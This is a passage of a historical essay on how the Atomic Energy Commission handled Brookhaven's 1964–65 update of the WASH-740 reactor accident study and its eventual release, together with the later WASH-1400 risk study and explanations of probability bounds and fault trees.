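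Before acting on the bill, the committee asked the AEC how likely a major accident was and how much harm it could do. The AEC passed the question to Brookhaven, where a team answered it in the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), better known as WASH-740. The team assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, or 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. In the worst of the three cases they calculated, the reactor lost its cooling water, the emergency cooling and the containment both failed, and about half of the radioactive material in the core escaped in very unfavourable weather. They estimated that this could kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of damage to property outside the plant.

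They were much less sure of the probability. They called it "exceedingly low" but said that reactors had not run long enough to provide dependable statistics. Their educated guess was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, a 10,000-fold range. Wellock (2021) writes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the AEC had polled experts and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

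WASH-740 had little influence on the law it was written for. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 with little debate. The $560 million it made available would have paid for 8 percent of the damage in Brookhaven's worst case, and victims would have had to ask Congress for the rest. They would also have had to win their claims under state law, which could mean proving negligence.

### Holifield's question

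The Act covered only reactors that the AEC licensed before August 1967. In 1963 the Jersey Central Power and Light Company was about to order a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, that it did not expect to finish until 1968. It asked whether a construction permit issued before the deadline would be enough. The AEC's lawyers thought it would, and the agency proposed a short amendment to remove any doubt.

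The amendment gave the coal industry an opportunity to attack federal support for nuclear power. Coal producers, railroads, the miners' union and others had formed the National Coal Policy Conference in 1959, and by 1963 it was openly campaigning against that support. In March 1964 Representative John Saylor, whose Pennsylvania district mined coal, introduced a rival bill that would have denied cover to any plant without an operating license by the deadline. He argued that if the nuclear industry and the AEC both thought nuclear plants were safe, taxpayers had no reason to insure them.

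Representative Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee defended the AEC's amendment, but he had opposed the original Act and still had doubts about it. At a hearing he asked Ramey, by then an AEC commissioner, whether the agency would update the Brookhaven study before it asked for a longer extension. Ramey said, "Yes, sir." In Walker's account Holifield asked quite casually, and there is no sign that either man expected trouble. Wellock calls the committee's request a major mistake, because larger reactors hold more radioactive material, so the consequences of a worst-case accident were bound to look worse.

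### What Brookhaven would not assume

The AEC gave the work to Clifford Beck, its deputy director of regulation, a physicist who had chaired the steering committee for the 1957 study. In July 1964 Brookhaven agreed to try to finish within three months. Kenneth Downes, the engineer who had directed the first study, led a team of ten scientists, and Beck recruited about ten officials to a new steering committee.

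The committee met on 5 August, before there were any results. Its members agreed that the report should be as objective as possible and should avoid both "over-pessimism", which might make the public less willing to accept nuclear energy, and "under-pessimism", which might look like a whitewash. Some expected good news, because engineers had seven more years of experience with reactors and newer plants had better containment and more safety equipment. But Oyster Creek would produce 515 megawatts of electricity, several times as much as the plant Brookhaven had studied in 1957.

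Two decisions by the Brookhaven scientists largely determined the outcome. They refused to estimate how likely an accident was, because they lacked the expertise and reliable data. They also refused to assume that safety systems would reduce the damage. Downes reminded the steering committee that Brookhaven's task was to calculate the worst imaginable accident, meaning the most pessimistic one that nobody could show to be impossible. He warned that the results would be "very horrible" if the team followed that rule strictly.

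Under this rule, an engineer could exclude a containment failure only by showing that it was impossible, not just unlikely. AEC officials pointed to recent experiments and technical improvements that might justify a more hopeful estimate, but Downes replied that their effects were unproven, insignificant or potentially defective. He said that no radiation would escape if the containment worked, but that a breach was entirely conceivable.

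By one of the team's estimates, an accident could kill as many as 45,000 people, about 13 times the 1957 figure. Brookhaven soon decided to leave out deaths and injuries because the numbers were so uncertain and sure to provoke an emotional reaction. The scientists therefore dropped the most alarming figure themselves, several months before the commissioners decided anything. Later accounts often omit this. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, for example, attributes the 45,000 deaths to "an updated 1965 issue" of the study. The AEC issued no such update in 1965, and the number is better treated as an early working estimate that the scientists did not trust enough to publish.

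The officials on the steering committee complained that a new report would be pointless if Brookhaven would neither estimate probabilities nor take the safety systems into account. David Okrent, who represented the AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, thought his colleagues secretly hoped another group would supply "optimistic probabilities". Beck agreed with him that the committee could not ignore the results just because they were unpleasant.

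Others worried less about the results than about who would read them. In November 1964 Stanley Szawlewicz, who worked in the AEC division that developed civilian reactors, warned that the coal lobby and opponents of particular reactor sites would quote the worst case and ignore any statement that it was incredible. He wanted Brookhaven to study "reasonable accidents" instead. William Cottrell, who ran the nuclear safety programme at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Downes that the study would harm the prospects of nuclear power. He was also disappointed that Downes had not used his group's experiments, which suggested that a damaged reactor would release less radioactive material than Brookhaven assumed.

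Downes answered Cottrell's objection at the next meeting, saying he knew of no data, including data from the recent experiments, that substantially reduced the worst case. The committee did not adopt Szawlewicz's proposal. Walker suggests that the committee may have found it contradictory to seek the upper limit of damage by studying less than the worst accident, or that the departure from the 1957 method would have been too obvious.

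### The bind over Price-Anderson

By the time the steering committee met on 16 December 1964, the AEC had conflicting needs for the study. If Brookhaven assumed that the containment would hold, the study would predict so little damage outside the plant that Congress might see no need to extend Price-Anderson. If Brookhaven assumed that everything failed, Congress would have an excellent reason to extend the Act, but so would the coal lobby and local opponents to fight every new plant.

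Downes described the worst case to the meeting. The core of a reactor producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity would melt and drop to the bottom of the steel vessel around it, where the temperature would pass 800 degrees Celsius within three hours. The safety systems would fail, and the containment would have a large hole in it. The accident could then spread radioactivity over an area the size of Pennsylvania.

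The Brookhaven experts also indicated that the consequences would be 40 to 100 times worse than in the 1957 study, but it is unclear what they were comparing. Their later estimate of property damage was less than two and a half times the 1957 figure, and the estimate of deaths they had discarded was 13 times the 1957 figure.

Beck told the meeting that the important question was how to present the numbers, since they were going to be higher and the AEC needed a worst-case estimate to get the Act extended. He proposed two reports. The first would be a general summary of 15 to 20 pages, from which readers would learn that the results were worse than in 1957 but not how much worse. The second would come out several months later with the data and calculations, and would not connect them with insurance.

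Beck insisted that he did not want to hide anything, since the AEC would publish both reports. Under his plan, the Joint Committee would be told only that the damage would be no smaller than the 1957 study had estimated, which he thought was enough to justify extending the Act. The detailed numbers would be published later, when Congress would probably have already acted, and readers would have to connect them to the Act themselves. Some of the AEC and Brookhaven staff seemed uneasy, but they agreed to try the plan.

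The plan was less candid than Beck made it sound, but far better than what the AEC eventually did, because it would have put the area, the damage and the assumptions on the public record within a year.

### A ceiling of one in 500

Beck also promised the meeting that he would push ahead with estimating the probability of an accident, hoping to show that one with such terrible consequences was very unlikely. He had hired the Planning Research Corporation, which was developing ways to estimate probabilities for other AEC projects. In January 1965 the firm reported that U.S. reactors of various types had together run for about 1,500 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). From this record, it was 95 percent certain that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor-year.

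The figure follows from how little anyone can learn from a short run of good luck. Suppose that each reactor has the same chance *p* of a catastrophe in any year, and that one year's luck does not affect another's. The probability of 1,500 reactor-years with no catastrophe is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 1,500 times. To find the upper limit, set this equal to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^1,500 = 0.05

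When *p* is small, the solution is very nearly 3 divided by the number of reactor-years:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ 1,500 = 1 in 500

If the true chance were higher than that, the probability of a clean record this long would have been less than 5 percent. The firm believed the true chance was lower but did not have enough data to show how much lower.

Wellock explains that this did not reassure the AEC because the agency expected the industry to grow. If 1,000 reactors each had a one-in-500 chance of a catastrophe each year, the country could expect two every year. That was the highest rate the record could not rule out, not a forecast, and the same record was equally compatible with one accident in a million years.

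| Chance of a catastrophe per reactor-year | Chance of seeing none in 1,500 reactor-years | Average rate with 1,000 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 5% | Two a year |
| 1 in 10,000 | 86% | One in 10 years |
| 1 in a million | 99.85% | One in 1,000 years |
| 1 in a billion | More than 99.99% | One in a million years |

A clean record was the likely result for every chance in the table smaller than one in 500, so the AEC could not tell from experience which row was correct. Bringing the ceiling down to one in a million would have taken about 3 million reactor-years without a catastrophe, or 3,000 years with 1,000 reactors. The record also covered various types of reactor, many of them unlike the large plants that utilities were ordering, and a good record with one type is weak evidence about another.

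A second estimate for the AEC combined expert judgment with some data on equipment failures and diagrams of reactor systems. According to Wellock, it gave accident probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. Even the highest of these would mean that a reactor had one accident every 100 million years, on average. The regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless. Even so, Beck wrote in his draft for the update that the chance might be as low as one in a billion, and he attributed this figure to the judgment of knowledgeable people.

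The draft was otherwise fairly frank. Beck wrote that there was good reason to think the chance of a serious accident exceedingly low, because engineers understood reactors better and had added new safeguards. But he also reported hundreds of minor incidents at plants in the previous seven years, including several in which cracks or corrosion in pressure vessels, control rods, pipes and valves could have led to serious accidents. Near-accidents are better evidence of the real danger than an expert's guess at a very small probability, so this passage would have been useful to people living near proposed plants.

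### The industry reads the drafts

Brookhaven finished its draft on consequences in late January 1965. The scientists listed their assumptions and the conditions that could lead to a catastrophe but gave no damage estimates. They wrote only that they had found no reason to think the damage would be less than in the 1957 study, and that "conceivably the damages could be substantially greater". Walker considers this "understated to the point of being misleading".

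In the separate technical document that Beck had planned, the team would report that an accident could contaminate 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometres (roughly 4,000 to 40,000 square miles) with significant levels of radioactivity and cause $17 billion of damage. The money under Price-Anderson would have covered about 3 percent of that sum.

Beck sent the probability and consequences drafts to the reactor safety committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's main association. AEC and Brookhaven staff hoped industry experts would find information that softened the conclusions. At a meeting in January, Beck asked whether the drafts had overlooked any important data and whether the AEC should publish the results in detail or in summary.

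The Forum's members questioned the assumptions and the basis for the probability estimates. Their chairman, Harold Vann, asked whether the findings meant that nobody should build any more reactors. Downes said no, but he thought they meant that the country had to place "complete reliance" on engineered safeguards. Anyone who lived near a reactor would have had at least as much interest in hearing this as the people who designed those safeguards.

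The Forum's committee suggested reducing the study to a few phrases saying that if all the safeguards failed, the results would be considerably worse than Brookhaven had estimated in 1957. Beck did not think this would work, because too many people knew how much work Brookhaven had done. In late February Vann wrote to him suggesting that the AEC have other experts reconsider the drafts and, in the meantime, tell the Joint Committee briefly that the update was not complete. Vann argued, reasonably, that a calculation becomes meaningless if its assumptions depart too far from reality. Many people at an American Nuclear Society meeting that month went further and wanted the AEC to abandon the update, because people had so often quoted the 1957 study out of context.

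Vann's committee was the only group outside the AEC and its laboratories that Walker records as reviewing the drafts at this stage. Its members had the technical knowledge to find errors, but they do not seem to have found any that changed the numbers. They also had more to lose from publication than almost anyone. They could read the unfinished report, which the AEC would not show to the towns where they wanted to build.

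### Palfrey's dissent

The AEC's five commissioners had heard nothing about the update's progress or problems until Beck briefed them on 17 March 1965. They feared that the worst-case figures would seriously slow the growth of nuclear power. They also knew they needed Price-Anderson, and that people outside the agency had heard about the drafts. They leaned towards Vann's suggestion of a short letter to the Joint Committee.

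One of them, John Palfrey, changed his mind, and on 25 March he sent his colleagues a memorandum urging them to publish. Palfrey was a law professor who had helped direct the Forum's study of government insurance in 1956, so he knew the reasoning behind Price-Anderson well.

Palfrey connected two positions that the AEC usually defended separately. The agency was considering whether to license reactors in cities, which made sense only if it trusted the safeguards, while telling Congress that the industry still needed government insurance. Together, he wrote, these positions meant that the AEC thought the danger small enough for whole cities to bear, yet too great for the companies that built and ran the reactors. If the AEC then delayed, rewrote or avoided publishing the Brookhaven work, it would "look still worse".

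One reply to this, which Walker does not record anyone making, is that a company may refuse a risk that is acceptable to society as a whole, because a single accident would bankrupt the company but not the country. Insurers have the same difficulty. When the Joint Committee pressed the two insurance pools in June to carry more of the risk, they offered only another $14 million and explained that their reserves were too small to spread the risk of a catastrophe. Their caution did not prove that they thought an accident likely.

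But the reply answers only half of Palfrey's point, because the insurers also did not know how large a risk they would be insuring. Suppose an accident would cost $17 billion. If its chance were one in a billion per reactor-year, a premium of $17 a year would cover the average loss from one reactor. At one in 500, the premium would have to be $34 million. The higher figure is certainly too high, because a core melt would do that much damage only if the containment also failed and the weather was bad. Even so, no one could set a sensible price within such a range. The people living around a city reactor would face the same uncertainty, and any loss above $560 million would fall on them unless Congress chose to pay.

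Palfrey was right that the public had a claim to the study, because the insurance law limited what people could recover from an accident and the update contained the best available estimate of the damage. His own reason was partly about the AEC's reputation, and he also saw the danger to it more clearly than his colleagues did.

### The two-page letter

On 21 April Beck told the steering committee that the commissioners were still considering a "Short Form" and a "Long Form". The Short Form consisted of a brief letter from Brookhaven to the AEC and another from the AEC to the Joint Committee. The Long Form added the full drafts on probability and consequences. By then the commissioners were no longer considering any version that included the worst numbers, which were the $17 billion and the contaminated area.

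In the end they chose neither. Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who chaired the AEC, showed Holifield a draft of a two-page letter that contained even less information than the Short Form. Holifield approved it, and Seaborg sent a slightly revised version to the Joint Committee on 18 June 1965, as its hearings on Price-Anderson approached.

Seaborg stressed in the letter that a catastrophe was very improbable, though the AEC could not call the likelihood "nonexistent". He wrote that the consequences could be "substantially more" than the 1957 study had estimated. He concluded that the answers to the committee's two questions "do not decrease but rather accentuate the need for Price-Anderson extension".

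Walker judges that Seaborg's letter accurately summarised the team's conclusions but deliberately obscured the work behind them. A member of Congress who read "substantially more" could not have told whether Seaborg meant $8 billion or $80 billion, or known that a laboratory had spent most of a year on the question. The letter was true but misleadingly vague, and Holifield, who had asked for the study, accepted it.

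The Joint Committee's hearings went smoothly for the AEC, partly because of an informal agreement it had made with the coal lobby that spring. The AEC would stop attacking coal plants for polluting the air, and the coal industry would stop attacking reactors on safety. Palfrey had written in May that it would serve nobody's interests for the two industries to attack each other. Walker finds no clear evidence that the AEC made the agreement with the update in mind, but the deal quieted the opponent the agency feared most. The coal representatives mentioned the update once, in passing, and concentrated on the subsidy and the Act's limits on citizens' right to sue.

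The AEC knew something about the danger of coal smoke, and the coal industry was the critic best placed to ask about the Brookhaven study. Each kept quiet about the other's hazard in return for the other's silence, so the public lost information about both.

The Joint Committee unanimously recommended a ten-year extension of the Act in August, and Congress passed it by a large majority. In 1966 Congress allowed victims of a large accident to recover money without proving that someone had been at fault. The amount available remained $560 million.

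### Denying that a report existed

Ramey heard that reporters for *Nucleonics*, a trade journal, had got Brookhaven scientists to admit that the study existed. He called the journal's editors and persuaded them to print nothing about it. Industry groups had asked to see the finished document, and the commissioners agreed to tell them that there would be no final report.

On 23 June Beck explained the outcome to his steering committee, whose members had not taken part in the commissioners' discussions. He wrote that it had taken "a long series of complicated maneuvers and negotiations" to produce a document acceptable to all responsible parties. He added that the update had not been completed. Walker calls this technically accurate but less than candid. Most of the drafting was done by March, and the update remained unfinished mainly because the commissioners did not want to publish it.

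In August David Pesonen, who had led the campaign against a proposed reactor at Bodega Bay in California, asked Palfrey for a copy of the new study. He had noticed that Palfrey mentioned it in a speech to the Atomic Industrial Forum in December 1964. Palfrey sent him Seaborg's letter instead. Pesonen wrote again in September to point out that the letter did not quite answer his request, since it seemed to imply that the update was complete. In October Palfrey conceded that the AEC had gone back over its earlier work, but he told Pesonen that "no new report is in existence or contemplated".

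The answer is depressing because Palfrey was the only commissioner who had argued in writing for publication. He could have defended each word, because the AEC had not approved a report and did not intend to. But he knew that Pesonen was asking about the Brookhaven work and that the drafts were in the agency's files.

Pesonen did not believe him. In *The Nation* on 18 October 1965, he accused the AEC of abandoning or suppressing a major study for the sake of public relations and the extension of Price-Anderson. He had no access to the drafts, but he got the story substantially right from Palfrey's speech, Seaborg's letter and reports of the industry's objections to publication. When the article prompted inquiries, the AEC repeated what Palfrey had told Pesonen and did not mention the extent or findings of Brookhaven's work.

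No one in Walker's account claimed that the drafts had to be secret for reasons of national security. Wellock writes that the AEC did not release the update but that it "was not secret". The Brookhaven scientists who talked to *Nucleonics* were not risking prison, and Ramey had to persuade the editors to keep quiet because he could not order them to. Outsiders could learn fairly easily that there was a study, but it was much harder to learn what was in it, because no law yet gave Pesonen a right to demand an unclassified document.

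Because the drafts were not classified, Palfrey could not honestly refuse Pesonen by saying that they were. He could have told him that the AEC had drafts and had decided not to publish them, but this would have invited Pesonen to ask why. Instead he chose words that implied there was nothing to release.

### The AEC's reasons and Walker's verdict

The officials who opposed publication had some good reasons. Brookhaven's worst case combined a melted core, the complete failure of the safeguards, a large hole in the containment and bad weather, and nobody could say how unlikely that combination was. A reader told that an accident might cost $17 billion would want to know the odds, and the AEC could only have answered that they were somewhere between one in 500 and almost zero. Opponents of nuclear power would surely have quoted the first figure without the explanation. Walker accepts that this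 fear was reasonable. He also thinks the new calculations added little to what reactor scientists already knew, since it was obvious that a complete failure would do more damage at a larger plant.

The AEC's experience with WASH-740 was less alarming than its officials supposed. The study, published in 1957, estimated that a reactor accident could kill thousands of people, yet Congress passed the insurance law and utilities went on to order larger reactors. Walker notes that opponents rarely mentioned the 1957 findings in the fights over sites at Bodega Bay and Malibu in California and Ravenswood in New York City. Wellock, by contrast, describes the study as the favourite reading of antinuclear critics and quotes Dixy Lee Ray, a later AEC chairman, who called it an "albatross around our necks". Ray joined the AEC in the 1970s, however, when the opposition was much larger. In 1965 the officials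 were mostly guessing about how critics would use the numbers.

The AEC had a better option than silence or an unexplained figure. It could have published Beck's draft on probability alongside Brookhaven's on consequences, added the damage estimates, and explained that the worst case and the one in 500 were both upper limits. The explanation would have taken a few pages, and some newspapers would have ignored it. But the AEC would have been the first to give the numbers and could have corrected misleading accounts of them. By withholding them, as Walker points out, it risked having to explain the same assumptions later in much more awkward circumstances.

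Walker considers the AEC's concern understandable and its decision to suppress the estimates "probably inevitable", but also unfortunate, ill-advised and inept. He thinks it was inept because the people the agency wanted to keep the study from already knew about it. He is more critical of how officials consulted the industry while refusing to inform the public, and of their evasions about whether the study existed. In his view, the AEC's commitment to developing nuclear power "compromised the integrity of its regulatory program".

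Calling the withholding "probably inevitable" seems too generous. Beck had a plan in December 1964 that would have published everything, and in March, three months before the commissioners sent the letter, Palfrey gave the others a clear argument for publication. No decision to publish would have satisfied the reactor developers, the industry and the Joint Committee all at once, but the commissioners did not need them all to agree. They could have voted to release the drafts, in which Brookhaven's scientists had already written most of what the public needed to read.

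## How the update came out, and the study made to replace it

The drafts stayed in the AEC's files for eight years. The agency refused to show them to opponents of nuclear power or to a US senator, then released them in 1973, apparently because a lawyer threatened to sue. By then it had hired a professor to direct a new study, which some AEC leaders hoped would make people forget the old figures.

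### Refusals and a promise

When David Pesonen's October 1965 article in *The Nation* prompted inquiries, the AEC replied, as it had to him, that no new report existed. Other opponents later asked for the update itself, and the AEC refused, according to Wellock. The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 gave them a legal right to ask, but the AEC risked little by refusing people who could not afford to sue.

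Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska was harder to ignore. The commissioners also refused to give him the existing update, but they promised "an entirely new revision" of WASH-740, the 1957 study. In early 1971 they split the work between two offices. One would describe the AEC's approach to safety, and the other, the regulatory staff, would calculate the consequences of accidents along with their probabilities. The regulatory staff had a few people, about $200,000 and dozens of licence applications to process, and they made no progress.

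The AEC first gave in to a demand for documents in 1972, over different papers. Myron Cherry, a lawyer for a coalition of environmental groups, demanded internal documents for the hearings on emergency cooling that began that January. After a threat to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, the commissioners overruled their own hearing board and released most of what Cherry wanted, mainly staff memoranda. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a book chapter from the AEC's last years, covers the dispute.

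Suing took much longer than threatening to sue. In October 1972 an Indiana chapter of the Izaak Walton League, a conservation group, sued for AEC records that it said it needed for a licensing proceeding. A federal judge decided the case, *Porter County Chap., Etc. v. United States Atom. En. Com'n* (1974), 22 months later. A licensing proceeding could easily have ended by then, so a lawyer who could get papers with a threat had good reason not to sue.

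### Who forced the release

Wellock writes that Cherry then threatened to sue for the update, and that the AEC's leaders concluded they had to release it. He dates this to the spring of 1973. The papers were public by September, when the AEC was trying to counter their effect at a Joint Committee hearing.

Daniel Ford gives a somewhat different account of how the AEC's files came out. Ford, a young economist, had joined the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1969. According to the summary of his 1982 book, *The cult of the atom*, the files came out through hundreds of Freedom of Information requests by him and his colleagues. That claim covers the AEC's secret safety files in general, so it does not contradict Wellock. Cherry and Ford had also worked on the same side in the 1972 hearings, Cherry as the lawyer and Ford as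 a technical questioner, so each account may describe part of the same campaign.

Cherry is the best candidate, but the evidence is too thin to be sure. Wellock wrote 48 years later, and he cites no source for the threat in the endnotes that the American Nuclear Society (ANS) printed with his article, although his account of those months draws on a notebook kept by Tom Murley, an AEC staff member. If Cherry never had to file a suit, there would be no court record either. A letter from Cherry or the commissioners' minutes could show whether his threat was decisive or just the last of several pressures.

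The release put the old estimate of 45,000 deaths in the news. If the AEC had published the drafts in 1965, the public would have seen the scientists' considered estimates of damage, with an explanation. Instead, the public got the working papers in 1973, including a number the scientists had not trusted.

### The New York Times and a letter from Oswego

On 10 November 1974 the *New York Times* published a report on the AEC's files. The next day Ruth Caplan, president of Ecology Action in Oswego, New York, wrote to L. Manning Muntzing, the AEC's director of regulation. According to Caplan (1974), the newspaper had reported that the AEC suppressed information on the effects of possible reactor accidents because publishing it would have hurt plans for nuclear plants at Nine Mile Point, near Oswego, and at Oyster Creek in New Jersey.

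This is one reader's summary of the article, so the motive she reports needs some care. In Walker's reconstruction, officials worried about the industry as a whole, and a concern for two particular plants would fit with this. Oyster Creek was the plant whose owner's question about insurance had led to the update.

Caplan asked for public hearings near Oswego on the revised WASH-740 before the AEC gave one reactor at Nine Mile Point a permanent operating licence and another a construction permit. She also asked the AEC to rescind the provisional licence of a third, the FitzPatrick plant. She acknowledged that the AEC did not usually reopen such matters but thought the suppression of evidence justified an exception. The people of Oswego lived eight miles from the site, she wrote, and did not want "to be sacrificed to the needs of the power industry".

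By that time the drafts had been available for more than a year, but Caplan wrote as if the information were new, and for her it probably was. A lawyer in Chicago or Washington could have the papers without anyone telling people living near a reactor what was in them.

### What "not secret" means for the charge of a cover-up

Wellock's remark that the update was unpublished but "not secret" is true in two ways. Nobody had classified it, since the entire civilian reactor programme had been unclassified for years, and many people in the industry and the opposition knew that Brookhaven had done the work, though they learned different things about it at different times.

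| What outsiders could know | From when | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven was revising the 1957 study | December 1964 | Commissioner Palfrey's speech to the industry |
| The damage could be "substantially more" than in 1957 | Summer of 1965 | The AEC's letter to the Joint Committee |
| The worst-case estimates | 1973 | The released papers |
| Why officials had not published them | By November 1974 | AEC files, as the *New York Times* reported |

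AEC officials tried to hide the study's existence, but the secret was already out. The charge of concealment is much stronger for the results. For eight years, nobody outside a small circle of officials, scientists and industry representatives could check the figures, and people who asked for them got evasive answers. Even Walker, who is fairly sympathetic to the AEC, refers to "covering up" Brookhaven's worst-case estimates.

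Ford's charge is broader. According to the summary of his book, senior AEC officials suppressed alarming reports and pressured their authors to keep quiet. The charge of suppression fits the update, but the charge of pressure fits it poorly. AEC officials argued with Brookhaven's scientists about their assumptions, but Walker does not describe anyone threatening them.

The drafts' unclassified status probably mattered most in 1973. Cherry could threaten a lawsuit because the AEC could not claim national security in court. The AEC might have argued that the papers were drafts, which the Freedom of Information Act partly protects, but its leaders evidently did not expect to win. If the study had been classified in 1965, the AEC would have had a much better answer to both Cherry and Gravel.

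### Why the AEC wanted probabilities

A year after the AEC shelved the update, the industry's main objection to it became much weaker. In 1965 the industry's reviewers had complained that the study made unrealistic assumptions, including that the containment would fail. In 1966, safety experts reviewing large reactors proposed for Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York recognised that a melting core might burn through the reactor vessel and breach the containment. People called this the "China syndrome", after a joke about how far down the core would go.

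Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later explained that the AEC could no longer argue that the damage described in WASH-740 was impossible, so it had to argue that such an accident was possible but extremely unlikely. That argument required an estimate of the probability, and the two estimates from 1965 were useless because one was frighteningly high and the other was too low to believe.

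The environmental laws of 1970 increased the pressure on the AEC. The agency left the most severe accidents, which it called Class 9, out of its environmental impact statements. It put their probability at about one in 100 million and said they were too unlikely to be credible. The new Environmental Protection Agency wanted that figure to rest on more than judgment, and in 1971 a federal court ordered the AEC to consider a broader range of hazards. In March 1973 the president's environmental advisers told the AEC that if it was "telling the world" that these accidents were incredible, it should also explain why it thought so.

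The Joint Committee had its own reason to want a study, because other committees were challenging its monopoly over atomic energy. Saul Levine, an AEC employee on loan to the Joint Committee, suggested that a study of accident risk would let the committee hold hearings and propose legislation. In March 1972 the AEC met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, whom it recruited to direct the work part-time. Although Rasmussen was an outsider, the study depended on the AEC for its money and much of its staff, and Levine later ran it from day to day.

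The AEC's general manager, R. E. Hollingsworth, thought the new report would "bury WASH-740". James Schlesinger, who had become chairman in 1971, expected it to show that reactor designs were grossly conservative. Stephen Hanauer, the technical adviser who met Rasmussen, was privately more doubtful and wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Wellock takes these words from a 1977 history by Ford, an opponent of the AEC.

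Commissioner James Ramey remembered how the update had ended, and he did not want Rasmussen to study the consequences of accidents until he had convincing probabilities. At a meeting in January 1973, his colleague Dixy Lee Ray pointed out that if Rasmussen left the consequences out, someone else could estimate them from WASH-740. Ramey answered, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." He gave way at the end of May, after Rasmussen offered a rough estimate that a core melt with serious health effects had a one in a million chance. Rasmussen's worst case was 1,400 early deaths, about a thirtieth of the figure in the released papers, with a probability of one in 10 billion years. He had not yet done much of the analysis, and Wellock considers that the estimate relied more on judgment than on method.

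The AEC approved a full study of consequences only after hearing a reassuring guess about what it would find. That September, Rasmussen told the Joint Committee that he expected the results to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power, and dismissed WASH-740's upper-limit calculations as "far from reality".

### How fault trees work

Engineers at Bell Labs developed the fault tree in 1962 for the ballistic missile programme. It lets an analyst estimate the chance of a failure that nobody has ever seen from the chances of smaller, common failures. The analyst begins with the failure, such as a cooling system that does not start, and works backwards to the faults that could cause it. If either of two faults could cause the failure alone, the analyst adds their chances, which is very nearly right when both are small. If the failure requires both, and one does not make the other more likely, the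 analyst multiplies their chances.

WASH-1400 combined this with an event tree, which starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens next as each safety system works or fails. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's safety work in 1975, illustrates the combination with a parachute jump. The jumper dies only if the main chute and the reserve both fail. The reserve fails if it tangles or does not open. It opens unless the rip cord breaks and the automatic opening device also fails. The device fails if its battery is dead or its altimeter malfunctions. The numbers below are invented.

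| Failure | Calculation | Chance per jump |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic device fails | 0.01 (battery) + 0.01 (altimeter) | 0.02 |
| Reserve does not open | 0.001 (rip cord) × 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| Reserve fails | 0.001 (tangle) + 0.00002 | 0.00102 |
| Both chutes fail | 0.001 (main chute) × 0.00102 | About one in a million |

The arithmetic is easy, but the answer depends on whether the tree includes every important cause of failure. Suppose the same person packs both chutes and, once in 10,000 jumps, makes the same mistake with each. The jumper's chance of dying is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than in the table. Every number in the table could be correct and the answer would still be badly wrong, because the analyst left out the chance that a single cause makes both chutes fail. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

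The AEC had already seen a real example. A reactor typically has a routine fault every year, such as an interruption to its water supply, and must then be able to shut down quickly. General Electric put the odds that the shutdown system would fail when needed at less than one in 400 trillion. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated one in a thousand. He allowed for a single defect disabling every copy of a component, as had happened to the shutdown relays of a reactor in West Germany. At that rate, 1,000 reactors would have one such failure a year. Hanauer called General Electric's estimate "nonsense".

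### One in 17,000

The AEC sent out the draft of WASH-1400 for comment in August 1974. Rasmussen's team concluded that the consequences of accidents would generally be low, but put the overall probability of an accident at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, almost 60 times the one in a million that AEC officials had come to expect. With 1,000 reactors, that would mean a core melt about every 17 years instead of every 1,000. *Wilson Quarterly*'s *Background Books* gives the study's figures as a loss of cooling water once in 2,000 reactor-years and a core melt once in 20,000.

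The sources of the danger were also a surprise. Regulators had concentrated on a few dramatic accidents, such as the rupture of a very large pipe, but the team found that more of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures. This is the best evidence that WASH-1400 was not a whitewash, whatever its sponsors wanted. A team trying only to please the AEC would have confirmed the figure Rasmussen had given the agency in May 1973.

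The study had two serious weaknesses. Its executive summary grew out of a section that Ramey had added to compare nuclear power with risks that people accept every day. The summary's charts compared 100 nuclear plants with air crashes, fires, earthquakes, hurricanes and meteors. Deaths in air crashes could be counted, but Rasmussen's figure for core melts came from a long chain of estimates, each uncertain. Putting both on one chart made them look equally well established.

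The other weakness was the analysis itself. Wellock thinks no regulatory report has been received as harshly, and he lists incomplete data, flawed calculations and limited peer review among the reasons. The AEC did share the draft this time. In December 1974 its regulatory staff sent Rasmussen comments from a task force that had consulted experts outside the staff (Atomic Energy Commission, 1974). That was a great improvement on 1965, when the only reviewers outside the AEC and its laboratories came from the industry. But comments on a finished draft are a poor substitute for independent reviewers who can check the calculations during the work. The Union of Concerned Scientists published its own evaluation, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), which disputed the government's use of the study as proof that reactors were safe.

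In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable. It did not reject fault trees or the analysis of how accidents begin, so Wellock calls this a partial rejection.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania followed in March. After a minor malfunction, cooling water escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had identified this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, as a major source of risk. The NRC then began to use the study's insights in its regulations, and engineers now regard it as the founding work of probabilistic risk assessment, but this recovery did not restore the number that the NRC had disowned. Wellock is the NRC's historian, and the agency still uses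 the method, so his account of the recovery is an insider's. But the study had pointed to small leaks and human error several years before the accident, which is true regardless of any bias in his account.

### Whether the withholding hurt the new study

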